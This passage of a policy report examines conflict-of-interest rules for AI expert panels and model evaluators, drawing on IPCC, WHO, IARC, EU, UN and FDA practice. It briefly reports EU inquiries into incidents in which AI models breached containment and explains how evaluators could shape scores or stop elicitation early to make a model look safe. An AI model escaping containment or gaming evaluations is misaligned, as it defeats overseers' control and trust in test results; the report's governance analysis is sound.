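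The council suggested borrowing from the US National Research Council, whose policy distinguished strong opinions from conflicts of interest, and current conflicts from potential ones. An IPCC background paper lists these features along with confidential forms and regular private discussions. The task group that guided the drafting of the IPCC's policy also considered international organizations' rules for salaried staff, but rejected them as inappropriate for volunteers and "a potential barrier to participation". AI agencies face the same trade-off with part-time experts, although climate scientists seldom have to give up millions of dollars to take part, as some AI experts might.

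### How the climate panel handles an author's shares

The current policy, IPCC (2024), covers the panel's leaders, lead authors, review editors and technical support staff. Each fills in a confidential form before starting and reports any changes every year. The form covers shares, bonds, stock options and short sales in any company with an interest in the subject. Authors may leave out broadly diversified funds they do not control. The policy requires disclosure of interests that are "significant and relevant" but sets no dollar threshold, and the form does not specifically request their value.

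Senior scientists from the relevant part of the IPCC review an author's form. They can refer hard cases to the conflict of interest committee, which consists of the panel's elected executive members and two lawyers from other UN bodies. The reviewers look for a solution with the author, such as selling the shares or stepping aside from certain discussions. An author who disagrees with the result can ask the committee to review it, but must comply in the meantime. Committee members may not judge their own cases.

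An author whose conflict cannot be resolved normally has to leave. The committee can make an exception for someone whose contribution is unique, if it can keep the conflict from harming the report. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for the exception. This is better for the public than the US waiver for advisory committees, which people have to request. Candidates for the panel's leadership cannot get an exception, so a conflict that the committee cannot resolve makes them ineligible for election.

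The IPCC policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from bias. A conflict exists if someone could secure "a direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions. A strong opinion is a bias, which the IPCC handles by choosing authors with different views. Under the same distinction, a researcher convinced that advanced AI was dangerous, or that the danger was exaggerated, could serve on an AI panel alongside people who disagreed. Balance works much less well for financial interests, because an author who owns Anthropic stock and one who owns OpenAI stock would both stand to lose money from a rule that hurt both companies.

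The panel considers only current interests, which include a pending job application but not the possibility of applying one day. Jacob Coxon's OpenAI equity would count, but the Anthropic equity he forfeited would not.

The definition would also exclude more people on an AI panel than it does at the IPCC. Climate reports seldom assess a named company, so an author who owns oil shares would find it hard to predict how a paragraph on sea levels would affect the share price. A report on the risks of the most capable AI models, however, would have to discuss the products of a few identifiable developers.

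### Health panels and "invited specialists"

The World Health Organization (WHO) convenes experts to answer narrower questions, such as who should receive a new vaccine. The experts declare their interests before the meeting. WHO staff then decide whether each expert may take part fully, with the interest disclosed publicly, must miss the part of the meeting that the interest affects, or may not take part at all. For many panels, WHO also publishes the members' names and short biographies in advance and invites comments. Unlike the IPCC's confidential system, this gives outsiders a chance to point out a company tie that an expert forgot or concealed.

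The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, convenes working groups to decide whether substances such as pesticides cause cancer. Experts who have essential knowledge but also a disqualifying conflict of interest may attend in limited numbers as "invited specialists". They can answer questions and join the discussion, but they cannot take part in the evaluation or draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data. They may write about other matters, such as how people are exposed to the substance.

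| | IPCC | WHO | IARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the declaration | Senior scientists, then a committee | WHO staff | IARC staff |
| What an expert with a serious conflict may do | Usually nothing until it is resolved | Some or none of the meeting | Inform the discussion, but not evaluate |
| What the public learns | Exceptions and the reasons for them | Relevant interests, in the report | Each participant's role and relevant interests |

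IARC's method keeps knowledge that a strict ban would lose, but it relies on separating information from influence, and a respected specialist can influence colleagues without voting. After IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, critics complained about the influence of an invited specialist who worked part-time for an environmental group. IARC replied that he had not drafted the assessment or taken part in the evaluation. Both the critics and IARC may be right, since the rules limit what a specialist may write and decide but not how much he or she persuades others.

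### The example researcher in three jobs

Suppose an international AI agency copies the UN's staff rules and hires the example researcher as an inspector. Below director level, the researcher would not automatically have to file a financial statement, but would still have to report the conflict and step aside from inspections of the two developers whose shares they own. Inspecting a third company could also be a problem, because a harsh finding might send its customers to the other two. The UN's definition of a conflict, unlike section 208, does not require a direct and predictable effect, so a cautious ethics office could keep the researcher away from every frontier developer. The researcher would then have almost no inspections to do until the lock-up ended and the shares could be sold. An American would also get no US tax relief on the sale.

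As a senior manager, the researcher would have to file a declaration, and for one of the top posts the ethics office would review it around the time of the appointment. The office would probably insist that the researcher sell the listed shares as soon as possible, since the researcher could not run the agency without being able to discuss the largest developers. The $500,000 of private shares are harder to deal with, because no ethics office can order a tender offer. The agency would have to grant an exception, divide the job or choose someone else. After an appointment, the public would learn about the shares only if the researcher agreed to publish a summary.

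If the researcher were a part-time adviser, the requirements would depend on which organization's approach the agency followed. Under the IPCC's policy, the researcher would disclose both stakes but not the index fund. If the whole report compared the risks of frontier models, stepping aside from a few paragraphs would not be enough, and the researcher would need a published exception. WHO's approach would allow the researcher to attend sessions on unrelated subjects, such as AI in schools. Under IARC's approach, the researcher could serve as an invited specialist and explain how the listed developer tests its models and where those tests tend to fail, but the other experts would write and agree on the assessment.

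The IPCC's policy disregards interests that have ended and can no longer reasonably affect behaviour. It sets no cooling-off period, so a researcher who sold all their shares in a former employer could become a lead author the next day and assess that company's models.

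## What do today's AI expert panels and evaluators require?

Two official panels of scientists now advise governments on advanced AI. The European Union's panel excludes anyone who works for an AI company but lets its members own shares in one, provided they declare them publicly. The United Nations' panel includes employees of several AI companies, and its first report contained no individual declarations. The rules for people who test AI models depend on who employs them, and the EU has only recently begun writing rules for private testing organizations.

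### How the EU dropped a ban on financial interests

The EU's panel helps to enforce the AI Act, the bloc's main law on AI. The European Commission appointed its 60 experts on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The experts advise the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, on how to test models and which ones pose the most serious risks. They can also formally warn the office about a dangerous model.

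This work already concerns named companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in autumn 2026 the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of their models. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission published the report on 25 November, six days after Anthropic's stock market listing. Any panel member who owned Anthropic shares would have had a clear financial interest in what the office concluded from the answers.

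The AI Act requires the experts to be independent of any "provider", which roughly means a company that develops AI systems or models and puts them on the market. It left the Commission to decide what independence means for someone who owns shares. The Commission's 2024 draft rules said that experts must not have "financial or other interests in a provider of AI systems", as quoted in *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organization.

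The final version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), is much looser.

| | Draft, 2024 | Final regulation, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and contracts with AI providers | Banned as "other interests" | Banned during the term of office |
| Shares in AI providers | Banned | Allowed, but experts must declare interests that could compromise their independence |
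| Selection criteria | Included "absence of conflict of interest" | Independence, impartiality and objectivity |

The ICCL had pointed out a contradiction in the draft. Under one article, the panel would have no conflicts of interest, but under the preamble, its organizers would consider "possible conflicts of interests" when assigning tasks. The ICCL wanted the Commission to amend the preamble, but the Commission left it unchanged and removed the commitment from the article.

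The regulation does not explain the change. One plausible reason is that the draft ban was too broad. Most large software companies provide AI systems of some kind, and the sentence the ICCL quoted sets no minimum value, so a single Microsoft share might have disqualified a candidate. The Commission could have exempted small holdings with a de minimis threshold, like the $15,000 limit in US law, and kept the ban for larger ones, but it chose to allow holdings of any size.

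The ban on contracts may still cover some people with equity. Employee stock options and promises to deliver restricted stock units are contracts with the company that granted them, so a former employee who still holds either is arguably in a "contractual relationship" with a provider. The regulation appears to ban only relationships that could affect an expert's independence, which would allow an expert to pay for a chatbot subscription but probably not to hold $8 million of options. It does not mention options, so the Commission would have to decide. Ordinary shares that a researcher bought or received years ago are much less likely to count as a contract.

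Former employees of AI companies can serve. Miles Brundage, lead author on the frontier AI auditing paper, worked at OpenAI until 2024 and is now a member. His former job does not show whether he owns any shares. The declarations are meant to disclose that for every member.

### What the EU's experts declare

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to submit a declaration of interests with their applications. The form, annexed to the call, covers jobs, consulting, board seats and research funding from the past five years, as well as patents, past testimony and the interests of close relatives.

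Candidates must declare any current investment in a company with an interest in the panel's work if it is worth more than €10,000 or gives them at least 5% of the votes. A form from the EU's Scientific Advice Mechanism, which covers scientific advice on other subjects, contains the same question and limits, so the Commission did not devise these figures with AI equity in mind.

The 5% test will rarely apply to experts who own shares in a frontier developer, since 5% of a company worth $1 trillion is $50 billion. But an expert with 5% of the votes in a start-up worth €100,000 would have to declare a stake worth only about €5,000.

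The €10,000 test is more useful, but it applies to each company separately. Someone with €9,000 in each of five AI companies would have €45,000 in the industry and could still answer "no". The form ends with a general question about anything else that might seem to undermine the expert's independence, which could cover such a portfolio if the expert thought to mention it.

The form has other gaps. Experts must name the company and describe the investment but don't have to state its value, so a €12,000 holding and a €12 million one could look identical. The tick boxes list "shares" and "other stock" but not options. The question also covers only current investments, so an expert who sold everything the day before applying would have none to report, though they would still have to disclose a recent job under the employment question.

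The form covers a broader range of family interests than section 208 does in the United States. Candidates must declare the relevant interests of their spouses, parents and children of any age, as far as they know them. An expert who passed shares to trusts for adult children, as US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did, would still have to declare those shares.

The European Commission publishes the declarations but instructs search engines to leave them out of their results. This probably protects the relatives whose finances appear on the forms, but it also makes a search for an expert's name and "OpenAI" unlikely to turn up the expert's declaration. Readers have to know about the panel's official page, where the Commission provides a single document with the biographies and declarations of all 60 members. The page doesn't give the total number of members who own AI shares.

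The forms stay online only while the member serves, and the Commission keeps the data only for the panel's term of office. US public reports remain available for six years. A journalist checking in 2029 whether a member owned shares during a 2026 investigation might find the evidence gone, unless someone had saved a copy.

### What happens when an expert declares shares

When a candidate declares an interest, Commission staff decide whether it might compromise the person's independence, or might reasonably appear to. If so, they can reject the candidate or appoint the person with restrictions. These might bar the member from attending certain meetings, drafting certain opinions, or discussing and voting on certain subjects.

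The Commission's list of remedies does not include selling the shares. A candidate could sell them and submit a new form, but the guidance does not direct officials to suggest this. The omission is odd, at least for listed shares with no lock-up.

Members must update their declarations whenever their circumstances change. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules and replace them from a reserve list. Dismissal would be a weak deterrent for an expert with a large stake, since most members have other jobs and the Commission pays them only for specific tasks.

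Whether restrictions work depends on how the panel makes decisions. A formal warning about a model needs the support of a majority of the members, so one shareholder has one vote out of 60. But small groups do much of the detailed work. For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur (lead author) and two contributors. A shareholder among those three could choose which evidence to include before the other 57 members saw a draft.

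The small groups may also see company secrets. A rapporteur backed by a third of the panel can ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer. If the office agrees, it shares the answers only with the rapporteur and contributors, who must first promise to use them solely for the stated purpose. That promise rules out trading on the information, but it would be safer to keep shareholders out of the group. The regulation lets the Commission do this, since the Commission must consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks.

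The example researcher, who owns $2 million of shares in a listed developer and $500,000 in a private one, could apply for the panel. The researcher no longer has a job or consulting contract in the industry, and so would probably pass the independence test. Both stakes are far above €10,000, so the researcher would have to declare them. The Commission might then appoint the researcher but assign other experts to any task that concerned either company. If most of the panel's work came to involve a handful of frontier developers, the researcher could do little except advise on general testing methods.

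### Should the EU have kept the ban?

The ICCL argued for strict rules in a letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), and in its comments on the draft two months later. It wanted any declared conflict of interest to disqualify a candidate. Experts with conflicts could still contribute through the advisory forum, a separate body in which companies and campaign groups have seats.

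The ICCL's best argument is that a company that dislikes a decision can ask a court to overturn it on the ground that the experts behind it were not impartial. The ICCL cited a March 2024 judgment in which the drug company D&A Pharma successfully challenged the Commission and the European Medicines Agency. The test was whether the experts appeared impartial from the outside, so the company did not need to show that anyone had acted in bad faith. A frontier developer could use the same argument to overturn a sound AI Office decision if a panel member who owned a competitor's shares had helped to write a warning about the developer's model.

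The ICCL also argued that AI companies had funded so much academic research that the Commission could not "actively manage" the resulting conflicts. It quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The letter also says that the Commission will not find it difficult to recruit an excellent and impartial panel. These claims are in tension because, if industry money has spread so widely that neutral academics are rare, as another official quoted in the letter said, the Commission would struggle to find 60 of them.

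Banning only shareholdings would mostly remove the tension. Many professors have received a research grant from a technology company, but far fewer are likely to own a large stake in one. A ban on holdings above €10,000 would therefore exclude fewer people than a ban on every conflict of interest, and it would address the interest that is easiest to measure.

Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, argued in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025) that the best AI researchers often have links to industry through grants, policy work or contracts to attack models to find weaknesses. Writing while the Commission was choosing the experts, he thought this need not be a problem if enough members have no such links and the panel is "impartial as a group".

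None of Zenner's examples involves shares, and a testing contract with a developer would probably have broken the final rules anyway. His argument is reasonable for opinions and past grants, where members with different backgrounds can correct one another. It is weaker for equity, because a strict rule could hurt all the shareholders at once. Even if the sixty members are impartial as a group, that helps little when three of them write the first draft.

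Zenner's point about the supply of experts was stronger. Member states had insisted on national quotas. Every country gets at least one seat if it has a suitable candidate, no country gets more than three, and at least four-fifths of the members (48 of the 60) must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Hundreds of people applied, but a small country such as Malta may have had only one or two specialists in advanced AI. A ban on owning shares would have done the panel little harm in France or Germany, but it might have excluded a small country's only strong candidate. The Commission was, however, allowed to leave a country without a seat.

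### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The panel writes an annual report on the opportunities and risks of AI outside the military. It cannot make rules or enforce them.

The United Nations' *FAQ* says the members must "disclose all financial, professional, or personal interests that could create a conflict of interest". This rule is stricter than the EU's form in one respect, because it sets no minimum value for disclosure. But the *FAQ* does not explain who reads the disclosures, what happens to a member with a conflict, or whether the public will see the forms.

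The founding resolution left most such questions open. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. Oweke represented a group of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. At the IPCC, the climate panel, member governments decide the conflict of interest policy. On the AI panel, two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs decide it. They are panel members themselves, so the rules they write would apply to their colleagues and to their own investments.

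Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel, but Oweke reports wide agreement that it should be independent of large technology companies. Even so, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists them:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft AI lab in Kenya
- Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind
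- Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta
- Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce

The EU's rules would have excluded all four while they kept those jobs. They would probably also have excluded Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, which develops its own AI models, and Román Orús, a co-founder of the Spanish AI company Multiverse Computing. Several of these members may well have equity in the industry they assess. Their employers are public knowledge, but an outsider would find it much harder to spot a professor on the panel who had kept $2 million of shares from an old job.

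The case for including company researchers is that they know things about current models that academics may not, and that a panel that only summarizes research has less power over a company than a regulator does. But more than 2,600 people applied to the UN panel, or about 65 for each place. That figure does not show how many were qualified, but it makes it harder to argue that the panel needed serving employees of AI companies.

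Before the panel existed, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, suggested a compromise. It recommended that each of the panel's working groups include no more than three experts with ties to industry, and that companies have their own advisory council. This kind of cap limits the number of people with a conflict but not the size of the conflict, so it would allow three experts with $10 million each in AI company shares but not four with $5,000 each.

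### The missing declarations

On 1 July 2026, ahead of its first full report in 2027, the UN Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report that the United Nations (2026) described as an independent scientific assessment. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that readers had no way to check its independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* [Independence]). They noted that the report contained no declarations of individual members' interests. It named the panel's funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each had given or on what conditions.

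Tucker and colleagues objected that the public had to take the UN panel's independence on trust, though they stressed that they had found no evidence that companies had captured it. They pointed out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The UN panel's report offered neither kind of assurance.

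They asked the UN to publish full declarations for all 40 members and to create a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. They thought disclosure alone was not enough, and the coin-jar experiments on biased advice support that view.

The critics disclosed their own ties. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network. Neither tie gave them an obvious reason to attack the panel. The disclosure took two short paragraphs, and the panel could easily have included a similar one for each member in its report.

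In September the dispute turned to the panel's donors. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after the British newspaper Byline Times investigated the panel's close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A form listing members' shares would not reveal these ties, because the money goes to the institution rather than into the expert's own portfolio. The same was true of Benjamin Buchanan, the White House adviser whose research centre relied on a foundation linked to an Anthropic investor.

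As of early December 2026, the UN did not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest policy for the panel.

| | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Employees of AI companies | Excluded | Allowed |
| Shares members must disclose | Over €10,000 in one company, or 5% of votes | Any that could create a conflict |
| Individual declarations | Public during the member's term | None in the first report |
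| Who sets the conflict rules | European Commission | The panel's own leaders |

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the EU's. The public can read about his interests because the EU requires it. He is the only person on both panels, so the EU's rules don't reveal the interests of the other 39 UN members.

### How a tester's shares could affect a result

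Panels mostly interpret evidence that other people produce. Much of it comes from evaluators, who test what AI models can do. An evaluator with shares in a developer may have more influence over a finding than a panel member, because small technical choices can greatly change a test result.

Scoring is one such choice. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem in a hacking test every time it tries. If the evaluator allows one attempt per problem, the model scores about 20%. If the evaluator allows five attempts and counts a problem as solved when any attempt succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both measurements are legitimate, so an evaluator who wanted the model to look safe could report the lower one without stating anything false.

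The result of an evaluation also depends on the evaluator's effort. Evaluators usually have to adjust their instructions and settings before a model shows its full ability, a process known as capability elicitation. An evaluator who stops after a day may conclude that a model cannot do something dangerous that it would have done after a week of adjustments. A shareholder might stop early in good faith because the reassuring result seemed plausible.

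In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, issued guidance that could limit this problem. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is meant for outside evaluators who run automated tests. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, calls it the network's first guide to best practice. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU.

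The guidance is technical and contains nothing on evaluators' shareholdings or independence. Several of its recommendations would still make a biased test easier to catch:

- Evaluators should record every setting they tried, including those they discarded, and explain their final choice.
- They should adjust their methods on one set of questions and report results from another, which they have not looked at in the meantime.
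- They should keep complete logs of what the model did, along with the exact version they tested.
- They should use the same scoring criteria for every model they compare.

A second evaluator with these records could see that the first had stopped after a day, or had made five attempts per problem and reported the results for only one. This guards against carelessness as well as financial bias, but only if someone competent reads the records, which may include thousands of pages of logs and confidential details about the model.

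The guidance also does not cover some of the work in which judgment matters most: interpreting results, testing a model's safeguards against deliberate attack, and measuring whether a model is inclined to misbehave. Good records would show that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking problems, but not whether that makes it too dangerous to release. An evaluator's shares could influence that judgment without leaving a trace in the logs.

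### Which rules cover the testers?

Testers who work for a government usually come under its general ethics rules. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department, so section 208 applies to its staff. Britain's AISI is also part of a government department, and British civil servants must declare shares whose value they could increase through their official position and follow any instructions about keeping or selling them.

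EU officials face a stricter rule than the outside experts who advise them. The EU's staff regulations bar officials from keeping an interest in a company their institution oversees if the interest is large enough to impair their independence. An AI Office official with $2 million of Anthropic stock would almost certainly have to sell it. A panel member with the same stake could keep it and help draft the questions that the official sends to Anthropic, unless the Commission restricted that member's work.

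These laws for officials don't cover private organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test frontier models. Any limit on what their staff may own has to come from their own policies or contracts. If the example researcher joined a private evaluator, the $2.5 million of AI shares would be a matter between the researcher and the new employer, unless a client or regulator insisted on disclosure.

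Shares can create a conflict for the organization as well as for its staff. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that assessors may own equity in an AI company or receive bonuses tied to its financial performance, and that many assessors are small and may rely on regular contracts from one developer. Suppose a testing firm earns $3 million of its $5 million annual revenue from a single developer. Even if its staff owned no shares, they could lose their jobs if that client left because it disliked a report. A rule against shareholdings would not reduce that risk, but a limit on the proportion of revenue from one client might.

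The EU panel's rules leave a similar gap. They ban contracts between an expert and an AI provider but do not mention contracts between the provider and the expert's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, is a member of the panel. An expert in his position would have to declare relevant support his organization received from AI companies. The Commission could then keep him off tasks involving those companies, but the regulation would not automatically exclude him.

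The EU is working on requirements for private evaluators. Under a code of practice linked to the AI Act, developers of the most powerful models can hire outside organizations to test them. In June 2026 the AI Office invited specialists to an online workshop, planned for 15 July, on how independent and qualified these organizations should be. In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission asked mainly for people who had tested such models or written influentially about testing them. Those criteria are sensible, but many of the people advising on the rules would probably have to follow them, and some might own shares that a strict rule would force them to sell.

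## What happened when other fields tightened their rules?

Two US health agencies tightened their conflict of interest rules in the 2000s, providing evidence on whether financial ties change experts' decisions and whether strict rules drive experts away. At the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, outside advisers with ties to a single company were more likely than their colleagues to vote for its product. The agency later cut its conflict of interest waivers to about 1% of participants or less and still filled more of its committee seats. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, most staff who answered a survey expected new rules to make it harder to keep people, but scientists did not resign at a higher rate in the first year. Most people in both cases probably had far less money at stake than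 a researcher leaving a frontier AI developer.

### Would FDA committees have voted differently?

The FDA consults committees of outside scientists about some new drugs. Members often vote on whether the agency should approve a drug, but the agency makes the final decision. Under section 208, a member with a disqualifying financial interest needs a waiver to take part.

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, examined 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees between 2001 and 2004. Peter Lurie worked for the campaign group Public Citizen, which had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers. The researchers collected the advisers' financial ties from meeting transcripts, since an official reads them out at the start of a meeting. At least one voting adviser had a tie at 73% of the meetings, but committee members stepped aside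 in only about 1% of cases.

At 76 of the meetings, the advisers voted yes or no on a specific drug. Lurie and colleagues recounted these votes, leaving out advisers with ties to the drug's maker or a competitor. The recount was less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it did not reverse the majority at any meeting. The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because many votes were unanimously in favour, and removing anyone from a unanimous yes vote shrinks the margin.

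The researchers also compared individual votes, leaving out the unanimous meetings. Advisers with any tie were about 10% more likely to vote for the drug than others at the same meeting, with a margin of error from 3% to 17%. If 50 out of 100 advisers without ties voted yes, about 55 out of 100 with ties would.

Advisers with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 20% more likely to vote for the drug, although a competitor would normally gain from its rejection. The researchers checked this result with a simulation that gave each of these advisers a random vote, with the same chance of a yes as the advisers without ties at that meeting. Over 100,000 runs, the simulation predicted about 30 favourable votes and almost never more than 35, but the advisers had actually cast 36. For ties to the drug's own maker, only 11 meetings were usable, too few to tell whether the ties mattered.

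The FDA took these results as a sign that advisers tended to vote against their own financial interests. It then paid a consulting firm to extend the study to medical devices and biological products such as vaccines, and to meetings up to early 2008. In *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) found no evidence that a financial interest made advisers more likely to vote for that interest. The FDA had reason to welcome this finding, but the firm started from Public Citizen's data, and its results for individual votes were in the same direction as the original ones.

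Lurie and colleagues suggested another explanation, that a tie to any drug company might indicate a generally favourable attitude to the industry. If the same is true in AI, an official who owns OpenAI shares might be lenient towards an Anthropic model, even though a financial interest in a competitor would suggest the opposite bias.

A 2005 meeting on the safety of three painkillers, which fell outside the study's dates, is a reason not to rely too much on the recount. Advisers who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for the other advisers. Without the advisers who had received fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. This is only one case, but a few biased votes can do the most damage when the vote is close and the drugs are already in wide use, as they were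 here.

### Ties to one company and ties to several

*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 drug committee members between 1997 and 2011. It separated members who had financial ties only to the company seeking approval from those who also had ties to its competitors.

She reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of a yes vote are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, and the odds ratio is the odds for members with ties divided by the odds for members without them. The last column below converts the ratios into percentages, assuming that members without ties vote yes 60% of the time.

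| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

The difference between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The other two differences are statistically significant, and the one for advisory boards is very large.

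Pham-Kanter's data cannot establish that the money caused the votes. Companies tend to invite scientists who already think well of their products, so some of these members might have voted yes without any payment. Ending the payments would solve the problem if the money caused the votes, but members who already believed in the product would have to be kept out of the vote to change the result. Similarly, a researcher who spent five years building a developer's safety tests may still trust those tests after selling every share.

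Many researchers who leave a frontier developer own shares only in that company, so they resemble the members with ties to one sponsor. The example researcher owns shares in two developers, but the listed stake is four times as large as the private one, so the researcher would usually still gain from a decision that helped the listed company at the private company's expense.

A later review of 18 studies, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand's *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, found mixed evidence on whether committee members' financial ties affected their votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial ties were more likely to support the product, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1.

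Much of that difference probably comes from companies choosing whom to bring. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 times that a drug's sponsor had flown a speaker to a meeting. The FDA encourages but does not require speakers to disclose such ties. An AI agency with strict rules for its own experts could still hear mainly from people whom developers had paid to attend its public hearings.

### The FDA had already excluded the largest shareholders

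The voting studies don't show how people with the largest stakes behave, a limitation that matters more for AI than for medicine. During the period Lurie and colleagues studied, the FDA automatically excluded anyone who had more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their net worth, invested in an affected company, so these people never voted. About 70% of the investments for which advisers disclosed a value were worth $25,000 or less.

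The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes a more recent waiver in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026). In January 2025, the FDA allowed a committee member to discuss a treatment for leg pain while owning shares in two competing firms. The shares were worth between $25,000 and $50,000, less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. The example researcher's listed stake alone is 20 times the FDA's old $100,000 limit.

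The modest effect in the voting studies may mean that financial ties rarely change an expert's mind, or that the FDA had removed the people most likely to be swayed. Either way, the results are a poor guide to how someone with $10 million of stock would vote.

### What happened after Congress limited waivers?

In 2007 Congress limited how many waivers the FDA could give its advisers. It set the limit as a share of meeting participants and lowered it every year until 2012, when it removed the limit. GAO gives the limit as 95% in fiscal year 2008 and 75% in 2012. These must be percentages of an earlier waiver rate rather than of all participants, because the FDA's commissioner put the 2010 limit at about 13% of participants. That earlier rate was therefore probably about 15%.

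The table's 2008 waiver data come from FDA's *Annual Report on the Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Vacancies* (2009), and the 2008 vacancy rate comes from FDA (2017), which also covers 2016. The 2009 and 2011 vacancy rates are from a letter by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (2011), and the 2013 rate is from Pink Sheet's *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve*. The last row uses FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*.

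| Fiscal year | Limit on waivers | Participants with waivers | Vacant seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yes | 6% | 35% |
| 2009 | Yes | 1% or less | 33% |
| 2011 | Yes | 1% or less | 23% |
| 2013 | No | 1% or less | 14% |
| 2016 | No | 0.8% | 11% |
| 2024 | No | 2.7% | 28% |

In the first year, the number of empty seats rose from 168 to 210. Critics of strict rules would predict such a rise, but one committee, on pharmaceutical science, accounted for 16 of the 42 extra vacancies. The FDA also gave waivers to only 47 of 781 participants, or 6%, well below the limit of probably about 14%.

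Vacancies then fell for several years as the limit on waivers tightened. They fell further after Congress removed the limit. Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform* had suggested in 2012 that this change could make seats easier to fill. But waivers stayed at 1% or less, so the FDA was evidently not filling the seats with people who needed waivers. By 2024, with no limit in force, more than a quarter of the seats were empty again. The limit on waivers does not appear to drive the vacancy rate.

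Strict rules may have excluded more scientists than the low number of waivers suggests. The 2007 law also required the FDA to check candidates' finances before appointing them, to reduce the need for waivers later. The FDA might never have appointed a scientist with large holdings, who would then not appear in the waiver figures.

The FDA also counts the people it contacts about a meeting who do not take part, and records whether a conflict was the reason.

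| | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 1,770 | 762 |
| Did not serve because of a potential conflict | 91 (5%) | 49 (6%) |
| Did not serve for other reasons | 638 (36%) | 264 (35%) |

Other reasons kept away five to seven times as many people as conflicts did. Some of those people may also have had a conflict, since saying a date is inconvenient is easier than filling in a long form about their investments. The figures also cover only people the FDA chose to contact. Even so, an agency with these numbers would probably gain more experts by changing its meeting dates than by relaxing its ethics rules.

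(The FDA has since issued corrections to its reports for 2016 to 2023. Its officials told GAO that the overall totals were accurate.)

### Were the replacements as good?

The most serious objection to strict rules is that an agency might fill its seats with less knowledgeable people, a problem that vacancy figures don't measure. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, made this argument in 2011. She told Congress that the FDA had trouble recruiting highly qualified panels and had delayed some meetings after its financial checks ruled out its nominees.

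The Project On Government Oversight replied that there were plenty of qualified people to choose from. It cited a survey of 2,914 academic researchers, almost half of whom had no ties to industry. About a third of those without ties were full professors. It also noted that 44% of the experts who wrote a set of guidelines for heart specialists had no financial conflict.

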